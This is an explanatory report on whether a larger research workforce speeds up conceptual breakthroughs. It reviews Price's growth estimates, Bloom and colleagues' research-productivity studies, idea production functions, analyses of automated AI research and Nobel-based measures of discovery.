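# Growth of scientific workforces and the rate of conceptual breakthroughs

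## The question and the growth of the scientific workforce

The number of professional researchers has grown for about three centuries, and for most of that time much faster than the population. Over the same period, only a small number of ideas, such as universal gravitation, natural selection and relativity, changed how researchers across a whole field think. Historians, economists and analysts of citation data disagree about how the growth of the workforce is connected to such ideas. A larger workforce may produce them sooner, or it may mostly produce more ordinary research.

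The question is how much sooner a field would reach a new concept if it had more researchers. Suppose a field would need fifty years with its present staff, and its staff then grows a thousandfold. If people can divide the work without loss, the concept arrives in about eighteen days. If speed rises only with the square root of the headcount, because researchers repeat each other's work, it takes about nineteen months. If the work is a series of steps that each depend on the one before and need only a few people, it still takes fifty years. These waits differ by up to a factor of a thousand, though each assumption is reasonable for some kind of research.

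Artificial intelligence has made the question practical. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Its hardest version concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far better than the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task, whose reasoning people might be unable to check. Some plans would leave much of this problem to the AI systems developed just before superintelligence. A developer would build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research at about human level with little human help, and then run very many copies of it. OpenAI set out such a plan in July 2023. Running that many copies is plausible because training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the chips used for training can later run many copies at once. Critics argue that alignment lacks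 concepts more than labour, and they doubt that many competent researchers would find concepts much faster than a few good ones.

Nobody has yet run that experiment with machines. The main evidence available is the record of human science, whose workforce has slowly grown to several times its earlier size.

### Price's curve and its ceiling

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, did more than anyone to measure this growth. His *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951) used *Physics Abstracts*, a journal that summarises new physics papers. The journal's running total closely followed an exponential curve between the two world wars, growing by a steady percentage each year. *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965) gave a doubling time of 10 to 15 years for both scientific literature and scientific manpower. He held that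 this pattern went back almost 300 years, to Newton's time, and had multiplied both by a little less than a million.

A millionfold increase is twenty doublings, which over 300 years means one every fifteen years, the slow end of Price's range. His estimates were loose in any case. Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield, in their foreword to Price's *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* (1986), put the growth at a hundred thousandfold. At fifteen years a doubling, human science took about a century and a half to grow a thousandfold. A company with enough chips might increase its number of AI systems doing research by a similar factor within months.

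Price's best-known remark, that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who ever lived were alive in the 1960s, follows from the doubling time alone. If the number of scientists doubles every fifteen years and a scientist lives for forty-five years after entering the profession, the number doubles three times in that span, and seven-eighths of all scientists in history entered during it. The remark would have been equally true in 1800, because it holds at any time during steady exponential growth.

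He also proposed a mechanism by which existing science generates new science. He estimated that the average paper receives one citation in each year after publication, and that a new paper needs about twelve citations to earlier work. Twelve existing papers therefore support one new paper a year, which is growth of roughly 8 percent. This is weaker support for the mechanism than it appears, because every citation one paper makes is one another receives, so the two figures have to agree with the growth rate whatever causes the growth.

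Such growth cannot continue for ever. *Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) quotes Price on where it would lead. Scientists and engineers already made up a couple of percent of the American labour force. Another hundredfold increase would give two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog, and Price put this "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. He expected the growth curve to bend into an S shape and flatten. In his 1965 paper, he noted that growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen short of the old trend since about 1950. He estimated that the bend takes about three doubling periods, and so expected what he called "virtual breakdown" in the leading countries between about 1980 and 1995.

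The slowdown that Price forecast did not happen. In *Is More Science Really Less Science?*, Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025) call the forecast strikingly false, pointing to some 3.5 million research papers published each year in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine in mainstream journals alone. They attribute this growth to the worldwide spread of higher education. Universities multiplied and made research part of their purpose, which created research posts on a scale Price had not foreseen.

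The verdict is a little unfair to him. His 1965 paper allowed that developing countries might keep world science growing at its usual rate while the leading nations slowed, and something like this happened. According to Tijssen and colleagues, China alone supplied 36 percent of the growth in the world's papers between 2000 and 2021. The ceiling also still applies. The OECD (2026), whose members are mostly rich countries, reports that researchers rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent of employment in its average member country between 2015 and 2024. At that pace the share would double about every twenty years and reach 100 percent in roughly 125 years.

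### Researchers and papers today

Worldwide counts of researchers usually come from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2021), in *How many researchers are there in the world?*, cite its figure of 7.8 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2013, about one person in a thousand. The number of scientists rose by 13.7 percent between 2014 and 2018, according to UN News' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science*. That increase would bring the total close to nine million. World spending on research and development also grew, by an average of 4.9 percent a year after inflation between 2015 and 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026).

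Who counts as a researcher matters here. The UNESCO series covers every field from physics to the arts, and includes master's and doctoral students who do research and people who manage research projects, according to Our World in Data's *Number of R&D researchers per million people* (2026). It counts full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their working hours on research count as one researcher. The OECD also includes managers and engineers who design and oversee projects. Much of this work is aimed at products, since business accounts for an estimated 73 percent of research spending in OECD countries, up from 67 percent in 2010 (OECD, 2026).

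The official count also leaves people out. Ayan and colleagues point out that the 7.8 million figure comes from employers' reports in the G20 countries, whereas universities in more than 160 countries award doctorates. The total is still too broad for the present purpose, because only a small part of the people it includes are looking for new fundamental ideas, and no statistical office counts that group.

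The recent figures are better for university science. Tijssen and colleagues compared the world's output of papers in Web of Science, a large citation database, with the number of university researchers in 47 countries that are OECD members or affiliates. From 2000 to 2021, the number of papers grew by 5.5 percent a year and roughly tripled, while the number of researchers roughly doubled. Papers per researcher rose from 2.0 to 3.3 but did not increase further after 2015.

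That ratio needs some care because it counts papers from every country and every kind of institution, but researchers only from universities in the 47 countries, though these countries produce more than 90 percent of the papers. Other measures show less improvement. Papers per unit of university research spending have fluctuated around the same level since 2003 or 2004, and Tijssen and colleagues cite Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière (2016), who found that the publication rate of individual authors has not risen.

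A doubling in two decades is growth of about 3.3 percent a year, and UNESCO's 13.7 percent over four years is nearly the same rate. Both imply a doubling time of around 21 years, compared with the 10 to 15 that Price reported. The workforce is still growing roughly exponentially, but more slowly than on his curve. Price was wrong to predict a breakdown, but he may have been partly right that growth would slow.

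The long-run growth in the number of papers is uncertain. In *Below the Surface*, Sobkowicz (2026) collects estimates of 4.1 percent a year over the whole modern era, about 5 percent since 1945, and 8 or 9 percent since 1980. He warns that part of the recent acceleration comes from databases covering more journals and from the inclusion of conference papers and preprints. Kang and colleagues (2024) report that between 1800 and 2020 the number of papers grew linearly, and only the citations between them grew exponentially.

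### Papers, useful results and new concepts

None of these figures measures the number of ideas. In 1965 Price made an early and rather discouraging conjecture that a field's standing grows with the logarithm of its number of authors, rather than in proportion to it. His reasoning was partly that a small core of authors writes much of the literature. On that rule, going from 100 authors to 1,000 adds as much standing as going from 100,000 to a million. He was guessing by analogy with the psychology of sensation, where equal steps in what people feel need equal multiples of the stimulus, and he offered no measurement of standing to test the guess.

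The question relies on the distinction between normal science and scientific revolutions, which the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn drew in his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn held that scientists spend nearly all their time on normal science. They share a paradigm, a set of accepted theories, methods and model solutions, and they work on problems that arise within it, such as measuring a constant more exactly, extending a theory to a new case, or removing a mismatch between prediction and observation. He compared these problems to puzzles because scientists assume that a solution exists and know roughly what it would look like. When enough mismatches resist every attempt to remove them, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, and a revolution may replace it with another that changes which questions make sense.

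Two episodes from astronomy show the difference. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. Mercury also strayed slightly from its predicted path, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet to explain it. Astronomers searched for this planet for decades, but it does not exist. The discrepancy was explained only in 1915, by Einstein's general theory of relativity, which gave a new account of gravity.

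More astronomers would probably have found Neptune sooner, but they could not have found the planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, because it does not exist. A larger workforce may still have helped indirectly, since it took many careful observations and long calculation to establish that Mercury's orbit departed from prediction. Kuhn argued more generally that precise normal science brings anomalies to light. His account implies that more scientists speed up the groundwork for revolutions, but it leaves open how much they speed up the revolutions themselves.

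This report therefore distinguishes between papers, useful results and breakthroughs. A paper is a unit of publication and may contain very little. A useful result solves a practical or scientific problem, as a better vaccine or a denser computer chip does. A breakthrough is a result that experts or later researchers treat as a major advance, and a conceptual breakthrough also gives a field a new central concept or framework. The discovery of Neptune was a breakthrough that left the theory of gravity unchanged, whereas general relativity was a conceptual breakthrough because it gave physics a new framework for understanding gravity.

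Much of the current disagreement depends on which of these a writer means. Baker and colleagues deny that growth has diluted science, partly because citation patterns in mainstream journals have remained stable. This is good evidence against the view that the extra papers are worthless, since researchers evidently still use them. But researchers cite papers all the time in normal science, so citation patterns would look much the same with or without new concepts. Sobkowicz, on the other side, insists that growth in output is not growth in discovery, though he concedes that his measures of discovery are disputed.

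### Three ways to measure breakthroughs

One way to measure the rate of breakthroughs is to rely on experts' judgement, either by counting prizes or by asking experts to rate past discoveries. The main weakness of counting prizes is that their number is limited. At most three people a year can win the Nobel Prize in physics, however many physicists there are, so a count of prizes cannot keep pace with a growing workforce even if discoveries do. Ratings have no such limit, but experts may need decades to see which discoveries mattered.

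A second approach, used by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, compares growth in technological performance, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a crop, with growth in the research effort behind it. The result depends on whether progress is measured in percentages or absolute amounts. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) illustrates this with chips. The number of transistors per chip and the number of people working on them both rose exponentially, so comparing the two totals shows constant productivity. If progress is instead measured as the percentage growth in transistors, which held steady while the workforce grew, productivity falls sharply. Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, defends using percentages. He argues that a new material that makes transistors 5 percent smaller along one dimension lets a maker fit 5 percent more on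 a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million, so a discovery of a given size corresponds to a given percentage. That seems right for chips but is less obvious for other technologies. In every case, the measure records useful results, and a new concept may contribute to those late or never.

Citation patterns are the third source. They cover millions of papers in every field, far more than any panel of judges could read. The best-known score, the disruption index, is high when later papers cite a work without citing the earlier work it built on, as one would expect if the new work had made its predecessors unnecessary. Its main weakness is that citation habits and database coverage change over the decades, so a trend in the score may reflect those changes rather than a change in the science.

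## Research output per researcher

The most detailed evidence on what each additional researcher adds is the comparison of technological progress with research effort by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. A revised version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), appeared in the *American Economic Review* with the same headline result. They start from a simple equation:

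growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The growth rate is the percentage by which some measure of technology improves in a year. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort. Growth therefore equals research productivity times research effort by definition, and the important question is how these two factors change over time. Many theories of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant. If it is, the same number of researchers can improve a technology by the same percentage every year indefinitely, and doubling their number doubles the percentage.

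Few firms publish how many people work on a given problem, but many report what they spend on research and development (R&D). Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "effective researchers" by dividing that spending by the average income of American men with a university degree. A firm that spends $50 million in a year when such men earn an average of $100,000 has 500 effective researchers, however it splits the money between salaries, machines and materials.

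Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average graduate wage. They use a wage because graduate pay rises faster than prices in a growing economy. A laboratory with a constant staff therefore spends more each year even after inflation, and adjusting only for inflation would show growing effort where there was none. The method also allows for some loss of talent, because if a firm hires the best people first and pays weaker recruits less, those recruits count for less in the total. However, the average graduate may become less able as more people go to university. Average graduate pay would then rise too slowly, and the method would count too many researchers in recent years. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with GDP per person in place of the wage and got similar results.

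### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. Chip makers kept up roughly this pace from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. If 1,000 researchers had produced this growth in 1971, it would have taken 18,000 in 2014, and each thousand would have contributed slightly less than 2 percentage points. If researchers had remained as productive as they were in 1971, the larger staff in 2014 would have doubled the number of transistors every six weeks.

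How far output per researcher fell depends on which research spending is counted. Semiconductors accounted for 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 and only 8 percent in 2010, so a large part of its later research had little to do with Moore's law. When Bloom and colleagues count each firm's spending only in proportion to semiconductors' share of its patents, the increase in researchers shrinks from 18-fold to 8-fold. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold increase, but Intel was a tiny firm in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's growth.

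The other cases vary widely, though nearly all point the same way:

| Case | Period | Increase in research effort | Change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold | 10 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | fell 52-fold | 7 |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | rose 1.3% a year | – |
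| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | fell 5-fold | 20 |
| Deaths from heart disease, effort counted in clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | fell 25-fold | 10 |
| Sales of US-listed firms | three decades | 3.8-fold | fell 9.2-fold | 6 |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | fell 41-fold | 13 |

Bloom and colleagues measured the productivity of research on disease by comparing years of life saved with the number of scientific publications. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. Cancer research had become more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so a field's productivity can rise for a while before it falls.

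The evidence from firms is weaker, because sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas. Even among firms, only 12 to 22 percent became more productive at research, depending on how many decades the sample covers.

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measure output by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic output that additional labour and capital do not explain. This growth slowed by less than half between the 1930s and the 2000s, and the rest of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the rise in research effort. On these figures, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep productivity growing at the same rate. The counts of researchers given earlier double only about every 21 years. Those counts cover the world and measure people rather than spending, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Bloom and colleagues'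 suggestion that slower growth in research effort may have contributed to the recent slowdown in productivity growth.

### The idea production function

The accounting describes the past. To work out what a larger workforce would achieve, economists use an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas:

dA/dt = α × S^λ × A^φ

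Here A is the stock of ideas, which in practice means the level of a technology, and dA/dt is the amount researchers add to it per year. S is the number of researchers, and α is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how research output changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles output, and if it is below 1, output less than doubles, usually because some researchers repeat each other's work. This loss is the duplication penalty, which economists also call "stepping on toes". Other kinds of crowding, such as queues for scarce equipment, would also lower λ.

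The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, as a new instrument might, and negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries. The burden of knowledge, the growing amount a newcomer must learn to reach the frontier of a field, also lowers φ. If φ is 1 and the number of researchers is constant, technology grows by a constant percentage, as the economist Paul Romer assumed in 1990. If φ is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more to technology than before in absolute terms but a smaller percentage.

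With λ set to 1, the estimates of Bloom and colleagues imply a φ of about 0.8 for chips and about −2.4 for the US economy. This means existing ideas helped chip designers more than they helped most other researchers. Chips are still the most famous case of falling research productivity. The industry added researchers so quickly that output per person fell steeply despite this advantage.

Now suppose that a field's staff suddenly grows and then stays at the new level. Its speed rises by the increase in staff to the power of λ, which gives the following results:

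| λ | Speed with 10 times the researchers | Time for progress that would have taken ten years | Speed with 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1 year | 1,000 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 2 years | 126 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 4 years | 16 times |

If φ is below 1, the faster percentage growth is temporary because the field uses up the easier ideas sooner, but the level of technology stays higher. Based on US figures, ten times as many researchers at every date would in the long run make productivity only about twice as high as it would otherwise have been.

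Bloom and colleagues say there is no consensus on the value of λ, and note that one earlier paper considered values above 1 because researchers may benefit from being part of a larger network. Their main results assume a value of 1. Lowering it to 0.75 increases the time research productivity takes to halve from 13 to 17 years in the US economy, and from 10 to 14 years for chips, so the finding of a decline hardly depends on λ. One exception is cancer research when effort is measured by publications, where a slight fall in productivity becomes a slight rise.

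Part of the difficulty is mathematical. When research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, the equation requires that

growth of technology = λ ÷ (1 − φ) × growth of research effort

Researchers can therefore estimate the ratio λ/(1 − φ) from a long record of steady growth, but not either exponent separately. The US record fits a λ of 1 with a φ of −2.4 about as well as a λ of 0.4 with a φ of −0.4. These pairs give similar forecasts for the distant future but very different forecasts for next year. If the workforce suddenly grew tenfold, research would speed up tenfold with a λ of 1, but only two and a half times with a λ of 0.4.

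This uncertainty matters a great deal for plans to run many copies of an AI researcher, because they depend on the effect of a very sudden increase in research. Bloom and colleagues suspect that λ is lower for sudden increases than for gradual ones. They say duplication could certainly be a problem if a country tried to double its research in a single year, but less of one if the growth took decades. A thousandfold increase within months would be far more abrupt than anything in their data.

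### Objections to the benchmark and the data

Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that Bloom et al.'s main result follows from defining an idea as a percentage improvement. Chip makers were adding transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity therefore rose about 64,000-fold when measured by the number of transistors added, although it fell 18-fold when measured by percentage growth.

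Bloom and colleagues concede much of this, calling their definition convenient and saying that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of inconsistency for measuring life expectancy in years but crop yields in percentages. Bloom and colleagues chose years because life expectancy had risen by a fairly constant number of years per decade, but crop yields had also risen linearly. If the unit is chosen to fit the shape of past progress, measured output will always look roughly constant, so research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

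This criticism of the method is fair, but it weakens the conclusion less than it might seem to. If corn yields rose by a constant number of bushels a year while seed research grew 23-fold, research productivity fell about 23-fold measured in bushels, compared with 52-fold measured in percentages. Total factor productivity is similar, since Guzey and colleagues themselves say it grew linearly from 1950 to 2014. Chips are the exception, because switching from percentages to absolute amounts reverses the result. Reversing it for medicine requires a stronger assumption, that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last. On one version of that assumption, Guzey and colleagues find that productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

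Their other main criticism concerns the count of chip researchers. They begin with the 8-fold increase that remains after removing research unrelated to semiconductors. They halve it on the assumption that semiconductor research spread to solar cells, sensors and other uses that don't increase transistor density. They then suppose that the most gifted engineers moved to software, leaving the average chip researcher a quarter as productive, which cancels the rest of the increase. Finally, they assume that ageing, bureaucratic firms made it twice as hard to get ideas into production. Together, these assumptions would mean that chip ideas became twice as easy to find.

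Guzey and colleagues do not believe this conclusion but offer it to show how sensitive the estimate is, and it does show that the 18-fold figure is uncertain. Of their adjustments, however, only the removal of unrelated research uses data on these firms. The adjustment for talent also overlaps with the wage method, which already gives less weight to staff who earn less. And if bureaucracy slows researchers down, it still helps explain why adding researchers achieves less, even though it has nothing to do with how hard ideas are to find.

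A deeper problem is that studying single technologies cannot show whether research output per researcher is falling overall. Progress on any one technology is likely to slow eventually, which Bloom calls "pretty obvious" in an interview quoted by Guzey and colleagues. The overall trend depends on whether new fields appear fast enough to compensate, as electric power followed steam. Bloom and colleagues therefore also examine the whole economy.

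Guzey and colleagues reply that total factor productivity is a terrible measure of innovation. In the United States, it fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italian total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though income per person had doubled. Recessions and badly allocated resources lower the measure, and free products such as Wikipedia add little to it.

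These faults are serious over a decade, or for a single country, but they are less convincing as an explanation of the American trend over seventy years. For research productivity to have stayed constant, true productivity growth would have had to rise 23-fold since the 1930s, to more than 30 percent a year. Free online services are valuable, but it is hard to believe that they account for so much unmeasured growth.

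Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that creating entirely new kinds of product may be as easy as ever if the number of people trying to do it has not grown and all the additional researchers have gone into improving existing products. They think this unlikely, because no growth model they know of predicts it when the population is growing. The same possibility is harder to dismiss for conceptual breakthroughs, since nobody knows how many of the additional researchers are looking for new concepts.

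### Ideas that bring less growth

All these calculations treat growth as a measure of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues measure the two separately. They linked patents to US Census Bureau records of private employers from 1977 to 2021, and asked how many patents research produces and how much growth follows from them.

In Fort and colleagues' data, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, which broadly matches what Bloom and colleagues found. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. Among firms listed on the stock market, patents per dollar fell, but citations and breakthrough patents per dollar rose. Following earlier work by Bryan Kelly and others, Fort and colleagues define a breakthrough patent as one whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles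 later ones. Manufacturers' share of these patents fell from 73 to 12 percent, so studies that look mainly at manufacturing miss most of them.

Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patents respond when it spends more on research. At the start of the period, a firm that raised its spending by 10 percent tended to get about 2.6 percent more patents. By the mid-2010s it got about 4.8 percent more. They caution that these estimates do not establish cause and effect. Even the later figure is less than half the 10 percent that a proportional response would give, so it offers little support for expecting ten times the research to bring ten times the ideas. However, it is not an estimate of λ, because it leaves out duplication between firms.

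The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken either. The part of growth that patents and size did not predict declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, and that changes in regulation or competition may also contribute.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether patents are a good measure of ideas. Fort and colleagues accept that patents cover only some ideas, and that the rest may have become harder to find. A firm may also use a patent to take sales from a rival, which raises its own growth without adding much to the economy. Bloom and colleagues similarly mention that established firms may have shifted towards research that defends their market position. If that happened on a large scale, patents could keep predicting growth for the firms that own them while growth in the whole economy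 stagnated.

The answer affects how much additional researchers would be worth. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a large number of AI researchers is exactly what the economy needs. If the obstacle is instead in turning ideas into growth, more ideas would help less.

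None of this evidence measures conceptual breakthroughs. General relativity would have left almost no trace in crop yields, sales or patents for decades after 1915. The studies give good reason to expect that steady technological improvement takes more and more research effort, but they are much weaker evidence of how many researchers it takes to produce a new framework. Counts of prize-level discoveries are more direct evidence of that.

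### When the technology does the research

Unlike corn breeding, AI research produces systems that can do part of the work of producing better ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea production function to this case, with A as algorithmic efficiency. If new methods let a developer train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power, efficiency has tripled.

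They ask whether progress could become a self-sustaining acceleration, in which efficiency grows at an ever higher rate although the human staff and the computing power stay the same. In the industries that Bloom and colleagues studied, existing technology did not help researchers nearly enough for that. AI has an additional loop. Higher efficiency makes models more capable, more capable models do more research, and the research raises efficiency again. Progress accelerates if this product is greater than 1:

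return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency

The return to research is the ratio λ/(1 − φ) from above. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. Data on computing power and test scores suggest that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) raises the index by 6.5 points. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

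Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a longer comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was little evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 percent per point. Meeting the condition would have required roughly an elevenfold gain over the same 16 points.

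They conclude that the loop is probably too weak, by a thin margin, for a self-sustaining acceleration at present, though it seems to be getting stronger. They think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent per point. But they also cite an estimate that efficiency has risen tenfold a year rather than threefold. If so, and if the other figures are right, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below their estimate of the actual gain. Two members of the team, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

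The problem with λ also affects this calculation. It takes the return to research from years in which effort and efficiency grew smoothly, and Cunningham and colleagues do not expect that relationship to hold exactly if AI suddenly increases research effort. They also describe several possible bottlenecks. AI researchers may need more computing power for experiments than their developers can supply, or human judgement may remain necessary at some stage. Further progress on one part of a problem can also stop helping much. Suppose two parts of training a model each use half of the computing power, and AI eventually makes one of them need almost none. Training then uses about half as much computing power as before, and further improvements to that part can reduce the total very little.

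Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help most where results are easy to check, such as making an algorithm run faster, and less where they are harder to check, such as finding a new architecture. They think it plausible that AI researchers will make rapid progress on measurable improvements while remaining worse at major breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings. But they do not treat the two as wholly separate, because a system trying only to raise a test score might find such a method by itself.

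## Counts of major discoveries against the number of scientists

Because the Nobel rules cap the number of prizes, prizes per scientist must fall as science grows, even if scientists are as good at making discoveries as ever. Researchers have therefore studied how important the winning discoveries were and how long the winners waited for their prizes. They have also counted the discoveries listed in histories of science, which don't limit the number per year.

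### How scientists rate the winning discoveries

For *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of prize-winning discoveries in their own fields and pick the more important one. In *Science is getting harder*, the economist Matt Clancy gives the example of a physicist who might have to choose between the Compton effect, which showed that light can bounce off electrons as if it were made of particles, and giant magnetoresistance, which made denser hard disks possible. According to UnHerd, 93 physicists from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs, or about fifteen each. Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often a discovery from each decade would be judged more important than one from another decade.

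Physicists gave the highest ratings to the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was developed, and generally lower ratings to the decades since. Chemists and medical researchers rated the second half of the twentieth century above the first, but their ratings show no clear trend within the second half. According to ArtsJournal's *We’re Spending More On Scientific Research But Are We Getting Less*, Collison and Nielsen concluded that the most important breakthroughs occur at a nearly constant rate while the money and time spent on science have grown enormously.

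Flat ratings suggest that the average discovery got worse. Clancy points out that the best discovery from a large pool of candidates should beat the best from a small one, and the pool grew a great deal between 1950 and 1980. Suppose it grew fourfold, which is two of Price's fifteen-year doublings. If discoveries were as good on average as before, four-fifths of the combined candidates would come from the later date, and the best one would have an 80% chance of coming from that date too. Chemists and medical researchers chose later discoveries only about half the time. Disagreement between judges would pull the figure towards a half, but some upward trend should have remained.

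This argument assumes that the best discoveries in a larger pool are better than the best in a smaller one. If there is a limit to how important a discovery can be, a growing science might instead produce more discoveries of equal importance, most of which would never win a prize. A survey that covers only winners would miss these discoveries. A better test would be to ask scientists to compare the winners with the best work that never won.

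### Time, fame and new fields

The ratings may also be unfair to recent work, whose consequences are still unfolding. Collison and Nielsen partly avoided this problem by stopping at the end of the 1980s. They say that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize, too few to rate. That count seems to cover only the 1990s, because by the time they wrote, the physics prize had also gone to the isolation of graphene in 2004 and the detection of gravitational waves in 2015. Their record of the 1980s is also incomplete, because experiments from the middle of that decade did not win the physics prize until 2025.

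Fame is harder to rule out as an explanation for the decline in physics. Most physics students learn about the Compton effect, but few learn much about giant magnetoresistance. Early discoveries also gain importance from the later work built on them. But chemists and medical researchers learn from textbooks too, and they did not favour the oldest work, so fame could explain some of the decline in physics but not all of it.

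The third objection is that the prizes miss new fields. Alfred Nobel chose the categories in 1895, and they include neither mathematics nor computer science. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) revisits a 2019 survey in which twenty scientists from nine disciplines nominated breakthrough papers. Of the ten papers with the most nominations, only Watson and Crick's on the structure of DNA won a Nobel Prize in the natural sciences. The others include Alan Turing's paper on computability, Edward Lorenz's on chaos and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models. The panel deliberately included fields without a prize, so the proportion means little, but the list shows how much the prizes leave out. If many of the additional scientists went into such fields, comparing Nobel discoveries with the whole workforce makes science look less productive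 than it is. This objection does not explain why discoveries in physics and chemistry were not rated more highly when those fields had many more scientists.

### The lengthening wait for a prize

A second kind of evidence is the delay between a discovery and its prize. Cowen and Southwood (2019) report in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* that the average delay in the three sciences has grown from fifteen years to twenty-five. Clancy found that before the 1970s, about 90 percent of the papers behind the awards had been published in the previous twenty years, but by 2015 only about half had. In one extreme case, Syukuro Manabe shared the 2021 physics prize for climate modelling he had done in the 1960s (Scientific American, *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends*).

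The physicist Santo Fortunato, who led a study of the growing delay between discoveries and their Nobel Prizes, suggested that science was "running out of fundamental discoveries", according to Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries*. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has argued that scientific genius is extinct because existing theories already explain so much, though National Geographic (2014) reports that not all physicists agree. Cowen and Southwood are more cautious and think recent breakthroughs may be less obvious, so committees need longer to see their merits.

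But the delay would also grow if science were producing more great discoveries than the committees could honour. Suppose physicists make three prizeworthy discoveries a year and the committee honours one. After thirty years, sixty are waiting. A committee that tries to honour people before they die will give most of its prizes to old work, however good the new work is. According to Scientific American, laureates also tend to be older than they once were when they do their prize-winning research, which leaves the committee less time to honour them.

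Clancy doubts that the committees think this way, because they still move quickly when a discovery is important enough. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won the 2020 chemistry prize for CRISPR, a method of editing genes, less than a decade after the main work. But there could still be a backlog that outstanding discoveries are allowed to skip. The delay alone is weak evidence for either view, and the ratings are more useful because they at least concern the discoveries themselves.

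### Lists without a limit

Historians' lists avoid the cap. Cowen and Southwood describe two of the largest. Isaac Asimov, the biochemist and science-fiction writer, compiled an encyclopaedia of 1,510 great scientists, whom Bruce Gary charted over time in 1993. Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans listed 8,583 advances in science and technology, and Jonathan Huebner analysed the 7,198 that came after the Dark Ages. The two series have a correlation of 0.85, though compilers who read the same histories would probably agree anyway.

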